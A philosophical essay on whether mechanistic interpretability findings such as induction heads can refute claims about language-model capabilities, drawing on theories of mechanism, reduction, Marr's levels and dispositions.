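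In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, Piccinini and Craver (2011) argue that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism with some of the structure left out, and that it becomes a full mechanistic explanation once researchers fill in that structure. For the context claim, the sketch might be "find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it". Researchers fill it in by identifying the head that records the previous token and the induction head that uses that record.

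The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro replies that Sternberg's explanation is already complete. If the question is why the response times were equal rather than different, "they checked every number" answers it, and naming the neurons would add nothing. Rumana accepts this for questions that contrast two outcomes, and for explanations of general types of behaviour, which different structures might produce. But Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver are right about a full explanation of one individual's behaviour on one occasion. This compromise suits AI well. Explaining why a particular model predicted a particular token requires knowing about the model's attention heads, but an evaluator asking why models in general benefit from context may not need that detail.

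### Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism

Most of a worm's parts have little to do with backing up. In 2007 Craver proposed a test, known as mutual manipulability, for deciding which parts belong to a mechanism. A part belongs if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. Neuroscientists can silence a touch-sensitive neuron and see whether the worm still backs up, or stimulate it and see whether the worm backs up without a touch. They can also touch the worm's head and record whether the neuron fires.

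For something to count as part of a mechanism, changing it must affect the behavior, and triggering the behavior must change it. Blood flow in the brain changes when people perform a mental task, but Craver argued that preventing the change would not stop them from performing it, so it isn't part of the mechanism. A worm without oxygen would not back up, but touching its head to make it back up doesn't change its oxygen supply, so the oxygen supply isn't part of the mechanism either.

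Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini objected that nobody can carry out the second half of the test as Craver described it. To show that the whole's behaviour makes a difference to a part, an experimenter would have to change the behaviour without also changing the part by another route. But the worm's backing up consists partly of its neurons firing, so anything that changes how the worm backs up must also change what some of its parts are doing.

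Craver and colleagues answer that the experimenter really intervenes on the input, such as the touch, and not on the whole behaviour. The revised test asks whether the part lies causally between the input and the output. It has three experiments and a further condition:

- Supply the input while inhibiting the part, and check whether the output changes.
- Stimulate the part directly, and check whether the output occurs.
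- Supply the input, and check whether the part becomes active as the output occurs.
- Make sure that the activity in these experiments matches in kind and in strength.

The matching condition rules out misleading results. For instance, overstimulating a neuron can kill it, but touching a worm's head with a hair never does, so the neuron's death is not part of how the worm responds to touch.

Interpretability researchers can run all three experiments on the context claim. They can give a model a long context and ablate its induction heads to see whether the loss rises. They can use activation patching to copy the heads' output from a run with a long context into a run with a short one, and see whether the loss falls. They can also lengthen the context and check whether the heads attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Patching also helps with the matching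 condition, because the model itself produced the copied activity.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, show that a part can pass the revised test even though the input never affects the output through it. To adapt their example, a head might respond to longer context only in computer code, but affect the loss only in prose, where it is active regardless of context length. If researchers record the head's activity on code, then ablate and stimulate it on prose, the head passes, even though another head may be responsible for the entire effect of context length on the loss. Researchers can avoid this mistake by holding the type of text fixed and blocking the other routes from input to output, which is much easier in a language model than in a worm.

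Failing the test doesn't show that a component is irrelevant, which is a more serious difficulty for anyone who wants to eliminate a capability. Removing one kidney may not change the concentration of someone's blood, because the other compensates, but both kidneys help to regulate it. Craver and colleagues accept this and offer their test only as a sufficient condition. Baumgartner and Casini object that it therefore can't separate the parts of a mechanism from everything else, which was the original purpose. Similarly, Sabry and Belz suggest that some models have redundant induction heads, so a head may be one of several that copy even if ablating it changes nothing.

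### Fodor's case against reduction

Even a complete mechanism in one model might not reduce the general claim about context. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that sciences such as psychology and economics can be respectable without reducing to physics. One example is Gresham's law, usually summarised as "bad money drives out good". Every exchange of money is a physical event, but it may involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque. Deriving the law from physics would require a bridge law linking monetary exchange to a physical property that all possible exchanges share. They almost certainly share no such property, so the physical description would be an endless list of alternatives.

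Fodor argues that the bridge law can't use the list itself, as a reductionist might suggest, because joining laws together with "or" doesn't produce another law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another that friction produces heat. But it isn't a law that sunlight-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat, because those alternatives don't form a natural kind. Fodor therefore separates a claim about events from a claim about kinds, which reductionists tend to treat as one. Every psychological event may be a physical event, even though no psychological kind corresponds to a physical kind.

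Fodor's argument already included computers. He thought it increasingly likely that machines could have psychological states, though they have no neurons. The context claim similarly holds, with exceptions, for transformers with either design of induction head, other kinds of neural network, and a person guessing the next word of a story. These systems have little in common internally, so Fodor would expect no single bridge law to cover them.

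Fodor would also treat the exceptions differently from Schaffner. Laws in the special sciences nearly always have exceptions, and Fodor expects lower-level science to explain those exceptions without changing the law. The copying mechanism explains why a model did worse on "Mrs Potter". An evaluator who follows Fodor can accept that explanation and still say that longer context lowers loss.

### Reduction within one kind of system

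Reductionists can reasonably reply that a reduction need not cover every system at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces this reply to David Lewis. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" seem to conflict until we add that one is about this week and the other about last week. Similarly, pain might be one kind of brain state in humans and another in molluscs. Temperature, too, is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but something else in a solid, a plasma or a vacuum, and physicists still count it as a model case of reduction. Jaegwon Kim proposed bridge laws restricted to one type of structure, such as "in systems of type S, a system is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P".

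A local bridge law for copying might apply only to transformers in which an earlier head records the previous token. GPT-2's alternative design would need its own law. It is hard to know how narrow these types of system have to be. Kim admitted that they would probably be narrower than species, and Terence Horgan suggested that even one person might realize the same mental state in several ways at a single moment. If a model copies with different heads in different passages, each bridge law might cover only a few passages. Fodor had warned that an economics with a separate kind of money for every physical form of money would avoid exceptions only by giving up generality.

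How much variety there is is an empirical question, and the evidence partly favours the reductionist. Neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying macaques, which would make little sense if the two species saw by unrelated means. Olsson and colleagues similarly found induction heads in models of very different sizes, as long as the models had more than one layer.

The answer also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. *Memory Consolidation, Multiple Realizations, and Modest Reductions* (Sullivan, 2008) discusses Shapiro's corkscrew example. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design both remove corks with a single lever, so the difference in material is trivial. A winged corkscrew uses two levers, so it is a different realization. By this standard, two models that use the same induction design in different layers realize copying in the same way. GPT-2's other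 design, which finds a position and shifts it forward by one, is more like the winged corkscrew.

Sullivan applies the idea to Bickle's main example of a successful reduction, which concerns how new memories become stable. For up to two days after several shocks to its tail, the sea mollusc *Aplysia* withdraws its gill more strongly when lightly touched. This learning depends on a chain of three molecules in a sensory neuron, and blocking any of them prevents it. Bickle and several neuroscientists think that the same molecular mechanisms stabilise memories in other species. Sullivan argues that the molecular states vary too much for the old kind of reduction, which identifies a mental state with one physical state. Species may still share a mechanism, but showing that they do would support a much more modest reduction than Bickle claims.

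### Whether mechanists are reductionists

Craver denies that mechanistic explanation is reductionist, while Bechtel and Schaffner think it is compatible with a reductionism that keeps the higher-level phenomenon. Molina Marchese (2026), in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, argues that mechanists are reductionists whether they accept it or not, because their explanations work only by identifying types. Types are stable kinds of structure that recur and do the same thing each time. On this view, anyone who explains the mind by such types treats psychological kinds as reducible to kinds of mechanism. That includes mechanists who say that causes operate only within a level and that parts make up wholes without causing them, even though this position seems to leave room for an irreducible mind.

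Molina Marchese is right that mechanists need types. "Induction head" names a type, and the explanation of copying would be useless if it applied to only one head in one model. But it doesn't follow that copying is identical to one type of mechanism. Molina Marchese acknowledges that different sub-mechanisms can realize the same higher-level phenomenon, and that philosophers have traditionally taken this to rule out type identities. A mechanist can therefore use types to explain how each system copies without claiming that all systems that copy share a type of mechanism.

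The argument works better against mechanists who claim that psychology is independent of neuroscience, but Piccinini and Craver don't claim this. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a short announcement of their joint paper, Piccinini says that psychological explanations describe aspects of the same mechanisms that neuroscientists describe. This is a local, conservative reductionism. Even Fodor could accept part of it, since he thought reduction was mainly meant to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences. He rejected only the further demand that each higher-level kind match a single lower-level one. A researcher who finds how one model copies from its context can explain the mechanism without meeting that demand, and has no reason to conclude that the model doesn't really copy.

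## The case that capabilities belong to a level mechanisms cannot refute

A bolder defence of capabilities is that no mechanism could refute a capability claim, because capabilities and mechanisms belong to different levels of description. The levels come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that we don't fully understand an information-processing system until we have described it at three levels.

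### Marr's cash register

Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. The most abstract is the computational level, which covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds, so it maps a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 4, to a single number, 7. To explain why it adds rather than multiplies, Marr listed what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles and paying for each should change the total. Returning an item for a refund should cancel its price. These conditions provably define addition, so someone who knows what the shop needs can work out what the machine should compute without opening it.

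The algorithmic level covers how the device represents numbers and what steps it follows. Cash registers usually work with ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry when a column exceeds 9. The implementation level covers the physical parts that perform these steps. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm without wires or transistors.

Marr never claimed that the levels were completely separate. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) described four "nearly independent" levels, but the three in *Vision* are "coupled, but only loosely". In the imaginary conversation that ends the book, a critic asks whether the levels are really independent. Marr answers "Not really", because the choice of algorithm depends on both the task and the hardware. The computational level is the most independent, since only the task determines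 what the system should compute.

### The autonomy argument

The autonomy argument places capabilities at the computational level. Saying that a model can add means saying which function it computes, in the mathematical sense of which output it gives for each input. Many algorithms compute the same function, and many physical systems can run the same algorithm. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, expresses this with two maps:

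$$S_{\text{impl}} \xrightarrow{\;g\;} S_{\text{alg}} \xrightarrow{\;h\;} S_{\text{comp}}$$

The map g takes each state of the implementation to a state of the algorithm, and h takes each state of the algorithm to a state at the computational level. Both maps are many-to-one, so we can't work out the algorithm from the function alone.

Suppose a model gives the right answers and researchers find an unexpected procedure inside it. If that procedure produces the answers, then the model computes the function, and the researchers have only learned which of many possible procedures it uses. If it doesn't, they have found the wrong part of the model and should keep looking. In either case, the finding doesn't refute the claim that the model has the capability. Fodor used the same idea, that one function can be realized in many ways, to argue that psychology need not reduce to physics, but here it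 supports a claim about a single system.

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, uses Marr's levels to defend a more modest claim, that a lower-level description of a system doesn't rule out a psychological one. Critics often object that a language model is "just" predicting the next word or multiplying matrices, so nobody needs psychological terms to explain it. Shevlin replies that almost any intelligent system has correct descriptions at several levels, and that scientists hope to describe human minds at all of them. This is a good reply to the critics, but it only shows that having a mechanism is compatible with having a capability. The autonomy argument requires that no mechanism could count against the capability.

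### Where circuits belong

Researchers who apply Marr's levels to language models disagree about which level circuits belong to. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place them at the implementation level, with induction heads as their example, and infer algorithms from behaviour, such as systematic errors. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also puts circuit studies at the implementation level. But Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, put single neurons at the implementation level and circuit analysis at the algorithmic level, as does *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, think that prompting is best at revealing what a model computes, that interpretability is best at revealing the implementation,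 and that the two meet at the algorithmic level.

The disagreement is understandable, because a good account of a circuit describes both an algorithm and its implementation. The rule by which induction heads copy is an algorithm, while a list of the heads that carry it out describes an implementation. Ku and colleagues themselves say that neural networks make these two levels hard to separate. The algorithmic and computational levels can be hard to separate too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with different circuits for clock arithmetic share a more abstract solution, which it calls both an algorithm and a computational-level solution.

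The autonomy argument doesn't depend on whether circuits belong to Marr's algorithmic level or his implementational level. Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, group these two lower levels together because both concern what happens inside the mechanism. If capabilities belong to the computational level, a circuit lies below them in either case.

### Two programs that add

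Two programs that add pairs of whole numbers provide a test of the argument. One works column by column and carries digits. The other looks up each answer in a table that has an entry for every pair with a sum of 1,000 or less. If we include zero and count 2 + 3 separately from 3 + 2, the table has 501,501 entries.

If the claim is that each program can add numbers with sums up to 1,000, the autonomy argument is correct. The programs compute the same function over that range, and finding a table inside the second one doesn't show that any of its answers are wrong.

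But people who say "it can add" rarely mean only sums up to 1,000. If the claim has no limit, the table refutes it. Given 500 + 501, the carrying program returns 1,001, but the table has no entry for that pair. Anyone who read the code could predict this without running either program. The code also supports the claim that the carrying program can add, since a mathematician can prove that carrying works for numbers of any length, which no finite set of tests could show.

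If a capability claim covers only inputs on which evaluators have tested a system, the tests have already settled the claim and no mechanism can overturn it. If the claim covers any untested inputs, two systems with identical test results may behave differently on those inputs, and their mechanisms are evidence about how.

The autonomy argument overlooks this because it equates producing the observed answers with computing the function. Many algorithms can compute the same function, so we can't infer the algorithm from the function. But each algorithm computes only one function, so someone who knew a model's whole algorithm could work out what the model computes.

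Marr expected algorithms for the same task to "fail in radically different ways" at the limits of their performance. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for matching the images from a person's two eyes. Both were based on the same computational theory, but experiments on human vision showed that the brain doesn't use the first and gave good evidence that it uses something like the second.

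### Two replies

A defender of autonomy can reply that the missing answer to 500 + 501, rather than the table, refutes the claim, and that an ordinary test would have exposed the gap. Sometimes evaluators can predict where a model will fail without looking inside it. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who reasoned that models trained to predict text should do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text. When GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time if it was 29, a number people write less often.

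The defender is right that a mechanism can refute the claim "it can add" only by showing what the system does or would do. But the autonomy argument was supposed to show that mechanisms can't refute such claims at all. In practice, evaluators also need to know where to test. If their benchmark stops at 1,000, they have no particular reason to try 1,001 until someone finds that the system is using a lookup table.

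The defender might also point out that the carrying program eventually fails when it runs out of memory. No physical machine can add numbers of unlimited length, so saying that one "can add" already means ignoring some failures. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) similarly defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions. But we need to know the mechanism to tell which failures to ignore. With more memory, the carrying program can add longer numbers by following the same instructions. The other program only gets a bigger table with blank entries, and someone else has to work out the sums to fill it. So it is reasonable to blame the carrying program's failure on its memory and the other program's on its method.

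Millière and Rathkopf agree that a giant lookup table of addition problems is not competence at addition, because it can't handle new cases. They also warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks a competence if it uses a different strategy from people. A model with a general addition algorithm can be competent even if no human adds that way. The arithmetic mechanisms that researchers have found in real language models are messier than either a lookup table or a general algorithm, but the test is still how far the procedure extends beyond the problems the model has seen.

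### The price of immunity

A defender could protect every capability claim from refutation by mechanisms by limiting it to the inputs that evaluators have tested, but "the model can add" would then only restate the test results. Such a claim would be of little use for predicting how the model will do on new problems.

Marr's computational level includes why a system computes what it does, which can help in choosing a range. A shop whose bills never exceed 1,000 could use the table forever, but an accountant could not. For a cash register, the shop's needs determine both the function and the range it must cover. A general-purpose language model has no single user whose needs could determine these, so evaluators have to state the range themselves.

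A mechanism may also show that a system computes a more limited function than people thought. The critic in Marr's imaginary conversation suggests that a brain might use only a "poor man's version" of the ideal computation. Marr agrees that this can happen and thinks it may explain why people are bad at judging an object's shape from its shading. Similarly, the second program can add, but only up to 1,000. Its table is a reason to narrow the claim that it can add, but not to conclude that it has no arithmetical capability.

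### Deep and shallow concepts

Some capability claims are about the mechanism, even within the tested range. Shevlin calls a psychological concept deep if whether it applies to a system depends on the system's algorithm and implementation, and shallow if it mostly doesn't. Belief and desire are relatively shallow on this account, while pain, nausea and mental imagery are deep.

Mental imagery is the most useful example. About 4 per cent of people report no mental images, a condition called aphantasia. Many of them can still judge whether two drawings show the same object rotated, and they tend to be slower but more accurate than other people. We say that they do the task without imagery, rather than with a different kind of imagery, because the concept covers how people do the task as well as whether they succeed. Lower-level facts can therefore rule out a mental state even when the behaviour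 is right. Shevlin calls such facts "spoilers".

One objection is that this is only a matter of vocabulary. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether computers can think to asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and an engineer learns nothing about fluids from this. Shevlin largely agrees, but thinks everyday concepts still matter when people ask everyday questions. Someone who wants to know whether an AI companion understands them may not be satisfied with a technical report on its architecture.

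Shevlin's distinction combines sensitivity to physical implementation with sensitivity to algorithms, and the two are worth separating for AI. Millière and Rathkopf point out that if the definition of a competence includes its physical implementation in humans, then no language model can have it, and no experiment is needed to show this. If the definition instead requires a certain kind of algorithm, evidence can bear on whether a model has the competence. Millière and Rathkopf's own notion of competence is deep only in this second sense, since it requires a general procedure but not neurons or human methods.

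### In-context learning, planning and reasoning

Most researchers give in-context learning a shallow definition. *Nested Learning* (2025) notes that the original definition, from 2020, applies to language models of any architecture, although later work often tied it to transformers. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) includes any use of earlier observations to improve later predictions, provided that the system learned to do this by training on many different sequences. That condition concerns the system's history and doesn't require any particular circuit. Under these definitions, finding that a model uses induction heads can't show that it lacks in-context learning. However, the 2020 definition requires the task to be new to the model, and a mechanism might show that the model had already learned it in training.

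Whether a model plans depends on how it produces its output. Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning as choosing a later token in advance and then producing tokens that lead up to it. A model that improvises picks each token as it comes. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, a rhyming task that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had solved by planning, and Gemma solved it by improvising. Both models could do the task, so researchers needed evidence from inside them to tell that only Claude had planned by this definition.

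Examining a model's internals doesn't always settle whether it has a capability. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes a search for rhyme planning in small open models. Changing activity at the line break, where a model might store a rhyme for the next line, had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 lines. The models may have chosen each rhyme only when they reached it. But they may also have planned in a way the researchers' tool couldn't detect, or been too small to plan, since Claude was hundreds of times larger. Evidence about mechanisms can more easily refute a claim that uses a deep concept, but researchers still have to show that they haven't missed the mechanism.

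People use "reasoning" as both a shallow and a deep concept. In the shallow sense, a model reasons if it solves new problems of a certain difficulty, and the mechanism matters only for predicting how far that success extends. In the deep sense, a model reasons only if it reaches its answers through steps that support them, so someone using this concept could deny that a model reasons even if it got every answer right. In *Machine understanding*, Keller and Eisenmann use a framework from Chen, Grimm and colleagues to describe a similar choice about "understanding". A machine may count as understanding if that requires only the right abilities, but not if it also requires adequate internal representations.

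Researchers cannot choose between these meanings by looking inside a model, because they need to know what a claim means before they can tell what would refute it. Whoever makes the claim chooses its meaning, but that choice is limited by how the audience will understand it. Evaluators who tell the public that a model "reasons" should expect people to take the word in its everyday sense, and should say so if they mean something narrower.

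They may also change their minds later. Shagrir and Bechtel point out that scientists often redescribe what they are explaining as they learn about the mechanism. For example, the geneticists George Beadle and Edward Tatum set out to explain how genes produce an organism's traits and ended up describing genes as producing enzymes, but they presented the new description as a discovery. An evaluator who claims that a model plans its rhymes, and then responds to evidence of improvisation by saying that "planning" only ever meant rhyming well, has withdrawn the original claim without admitting it.

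## Capabilities as dispositions, and the internal structures that ground them

If the claim that a model can add covers sums nobody has tried, it is partly a claim about what the model would do if given those sums. Philosophers call a property dispositional when it concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions, and their standard example is fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, because it would break if someone did. Most philosophers think that something about the glass as it is now, such as the bonding between its molecules, makes it fragile. They call this the categorical basis of the fragility, or its causal basis when they want to stress that it helps cause the breaking. If capabilities are dispositions, interpretability researchers may be finding their bases. This would explain why evaluators define a capability by what a model does, and why the model's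 internals also matter.

### Masks, finks and mimics

On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent that stimulus. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine accepted this analysis. Evaluators rely on something like it when they give a model a problem and treat success or failure as settling whether the model has the capability.

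The analysis has several kinds of counterexample. Suppose someone packs a fragile glass in thick padding. The glass is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if someone struck it, because the padding absorbs the blow. Philosophers call the padding a mask.

David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, imagines a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass. If anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that hardens it before it can break. For now the glass is still exactly like the others from the same production line, so it is as fragile as they are, but it wouldn't break if struck. A disposition that would vanish as soon as anyone tested it is called finkish, and whatever would remove it is a fink. C. B. Martin, who devised the first such cases, used a machine that cuts off a live wire when a conductor touches it. A fast circuit breaker does nearly the same thing. A mask, by contrast,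 leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect.

A mimic produces the response without the disposition. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck. In another of Lewis's stories, the Hater of Styrofoam tears apart any dish he hears making that sound. The dish would therefore end up broken if it were struck within his earshot.

Finks matter least for language models, because an ordinary prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Masks and mimics matter more, because a mask can make a capable model fail a test and a mimic can make an incapable one pass.

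### Lewis's repair

Lewis kept the conditional but added a basis, which is an intrinsic property, one that doesn't depend on the thing's surroundings. In his analysis, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it has an intrinsic property that would, together with the stimulus, cause that response if the thing underwent the stimulus and kept the property for long enough. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because its molecular bonding would help cause it to break if it were struck and the bonding lasted.

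The basis has to be intrinsic to the thing that has the disposition, as the case of Willie shows. Willie is a weak pacifist, but picking a fight with him is dangerous because his very large brother, who is not a pacifist, would defend him. The disposition that protects Willie belongs to his brother. Similarly, if a language model sends every sum to a calculator program, the calculator has the disposition to get sums right, and the language model has only the disposition to use the calculator.

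Lewis also required B to be everything the thing itself contributes to the cause. Otherwise, a glass with only half of what it needs to break would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half. By this standard, one attention head that contributes to a model's success is only part of the basis.

Lewis rejected the simpler test of asking what would happen if the glass stayed exactly as it is, because a glass that couldn't bend or vibrate would never break. Similarly, a researcher who applies Lewis's test to a model should hold its weights fixed but let its activity change, since a model with frozen activity couldn't respond to a prompt.

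The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that this repair handles finks but seems not to handle masks or mimics. The packed glass keeps its bonding but still doesn't break. The styrofoam dish keeps the structure that makes the sound, and that structure helps cause its destruction.

Lewis thought that these cases concern the meaning of words such as "fragile". We could say that an antidote masks a poison's disposition to kill, or that the poison was only ever disposed to kill people who hadn't taken the antidote. Lewis thought this may be only a difference in "book-keeping". As for the styrofoam dish, "fragile" may imply breaking through a certain direct and standard process. Not every concept requires such a process, since we call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

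This reply is hard to reconcile with Lewis's own argument about finks, which assumed that two intrinsically identical things have the same dispositions. If the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, its dispositions differ from those of an identical glass without padding.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead propose that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the situations in which it is struck. This allows comparisons, since one glass may break in more situations than another, and it resembles how evaluators report accuracy. It also raises the problem, familiar from benchmarks, of which situations to include and how much weight to give each. Gebharter and Fischer (2019), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, look for a causal structure in which bringing about the stimulus raises the probability of the response in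 certain circumstances. An interpretability researcher could test for that directly.

### What it means for a model to try

AI evaluators usually allow for masks by counting a model as able to do something if it does it reliably under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, object that this standard also counts mimics as capabilities. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition.

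Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model has a capability to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries". An output, even a wrong one, counts as an attempt at X if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at X. This doesn't imply that the model has intentions. One test is to change the input and see how the output changes. If a model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but changing "+" to "plus" should not. The model that was told to output 57 fails this test because its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24.

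A formula shows how this differs from ordinary accuracy. Let t be the share of questions on which the model makes an attempt, s its success rate on those questions, and c its success rate on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$A = t\,s + (1-t)\,c$$

Suppose one model refuses 40 questions out of 100 and works out the other 60 correctly, so t is 0.6, s is 1 and c is 0. A second model has memorised 60 of the answers and never works anything out, so t is 0 and c is 0.6. Both score 60 per cent, but only the first has shown the capability.

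Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain why prompting and training affect scores differently. Worked examples in a prompt can raise t by showing the model which task to attempt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raises s. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers t, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can often bring back the harmful behaviour.

For Harding and Sharadin, the background conditions include everything outside the model's core function, which turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. That covers the prompt, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, any content filter, and even the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They compare these conditions to the lighting in a room where someone is inspecting vases for forgeries. To compare two models fairly, evaluators should look for the conditions in which each does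 best. To find out what a particular product can do, they should hold fixed whatever its users can't change, which often leaves only the prompt to vary. If a perfect filter blocked all hate speech, the product would be unable to produce it, but the model inside would keep the general ability.

One difficulty, which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge, is that a high success rate means little if the model rarely tries. Another arises if, after training, no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action available to the model would lead to the result.

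Harding and Sharadin accept evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. Changing the input can't distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. In translation, nearly any change to the text is relevant, so evaluators may have no irrelevant changes to test. In such cases, researchers may need to intervene on the model's internal representations to find out what it was doing. For Harding and Sharadin, a mechanism is evidence about whether an output was an attempt. Lewis gives internal structure a larger role, because he holds that having a suitable basis is part of having a disposition.

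### Whether a capability causes anything

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) argued in *Three theses about dispositions* that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and is not itself causally active.

Their argument for the first thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, considers an object that is knocked in a deterministic world. The object is bound either to break or not to break, and if it is bound not to break, it isn't fragile. So if it is fragile, something must be sufficient to cause the breaking. The argument applies to a language model with fixed weights that always outputs the highest-scoring token, because the weights and the prompt then determine the answer. But it shows only that the weights as a whole provide a basis for the capability, and gives no reason to expect a circuit small enough for anyone to understand.

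They argued for the second thesis by pointing out that things are fragile for different reasons. Some have an irregular atomic structure, and others have weak bonds between their molecules. Fragility can't be identical to both of these properties, because they are different from each other. On this view, fragility is a second-order property, the property of having some property or other that leads to breaking. The third thesis follows if the basis and the blow are together enough to cause the breaking, since there is then nothing left for fragility to cause.

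If capabilities work in the same way, a model's right answers are caused by its circuits, never by its reasoning capability, and "it got the answer because it can reason" is a weak explanation. It resembles the explanation in Molière's play that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue". Citing the model's ability to reason rules out luck, but it doesn't explain how the model reached the answer.

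Jonathan Schaffer objects that an event can have more than one sufficient cause. For example, when a big rock breaks a window, each half of the rock might have been enough to break it. Lewis instead says that the glass's having the bonding and its being fragile are a single event, so neither rules out the other as the cause.

D. M. Armstrong identified a disposition with its basis. If fragility is whatever property plays a certain causal role, and bonding plays that role in this glass, then in this glass fragility is bonding. On this view, a capability would be as much a cause as the circuit underlying it, but two models with different circuits would have different capabilities under the same name. Stephen Mumford avoids this problem by identifying only the instances, so that this glass's fragility is this glass's bonding, though fragility in general isn't bonding. A capability could then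 be a cause in each model and still be shared by different models. Elizabeth Prior had anticipated this move in 1985 and objected that it is unclear how two different properties could have the same instance.

Other philosophers, including Jennifer McKitrick and George Molnar, think that a disposition can exist without any separate basis. They often cite fundamental particles such as electrons, which are disposed to repel one another but have no known parts that could explain why. Such a disposition could be a cause in its own right. But such examples give little reason to think that a model's capabilities lack a basis, because a model has many parts and changing its weights can change what it does.

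The basis of a capability may itself be a disposition. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by how they respond to repeated random tokens, so the term already describes what such a head would do. To describe a basis without mentioning its effects, one would have to go down to the weights. Evaluators don't need to settle this. Explaining a broad disposition by a narrower one is still progress, and as Lewis points out about the glass, both sides can agree that it has the bonding and that it has some basis for breaking, while disagreeing about which of these to call fragility.

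### Masked or absent

Millière and Rathkopf warn evaluators not to assume that every failure shows a lack of competence. They describe three things that can make a competent model perform badly, and all three are masks in the philosophers' sense.

A test may require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank gave models pairs of sentences, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and asked which was better English. They also compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did, so a model may track grammar without being able to report on it.

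A model may also have too little computation available. Researchers could choose how many times one experimental model repeated an internal step before answering. In one puzzle, someone making lamps from glow sticks and jars had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more repetitions it correctly favoured "glow sticks".

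Millière and Rathkopf call the third mask mechanistic interference, which happens when a model has a mechanism that could solve the problem but another process disrupts it.

An enthusiast can use masks to excuse any failure. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did badly without running code. But a critic could say that keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar order is part of the analogy.

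To decide such cases, Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure comes from the parts of the model that explain its successes. If it comes from other parts, the demand is separate from the capability. Evaluators therefore need to identify the capability's basis, the parts that produce the successes, to apply this criterion. Researchers must also check that the model uses what they find, since they can sometimes decode a circuit that contributes little to its behaviour.

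Counting letters is a simple example. A tokenizer may split "strawberry" into two or three pieces, and the model receives a number for each piece rather than the letters. Earlier chatbots often miscounted the r's, which could suggest that they couldn't count. Putting spaces between the letters is one way to check, because the tokenizer then usually gives each letter its own token. If the model now counts correctly, tokenization was masking its ability. If it still fails, something else may be masking the ability, or the model may lack it. GPT-4 did much better with 30 letters than with 29, so tokenization can't be the only thing that interferes.

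Researchers could look for components that keep a tally. They could run the model on the spaced-out word and copy the activity that represents its letters into a run on the ordinary word. If the model then gave the right number, its counting mechanism was intact and had only lacked the letters. If they found no tally even when the letters were separate, the model would more probably lack the ability, although they might have missed the tally.

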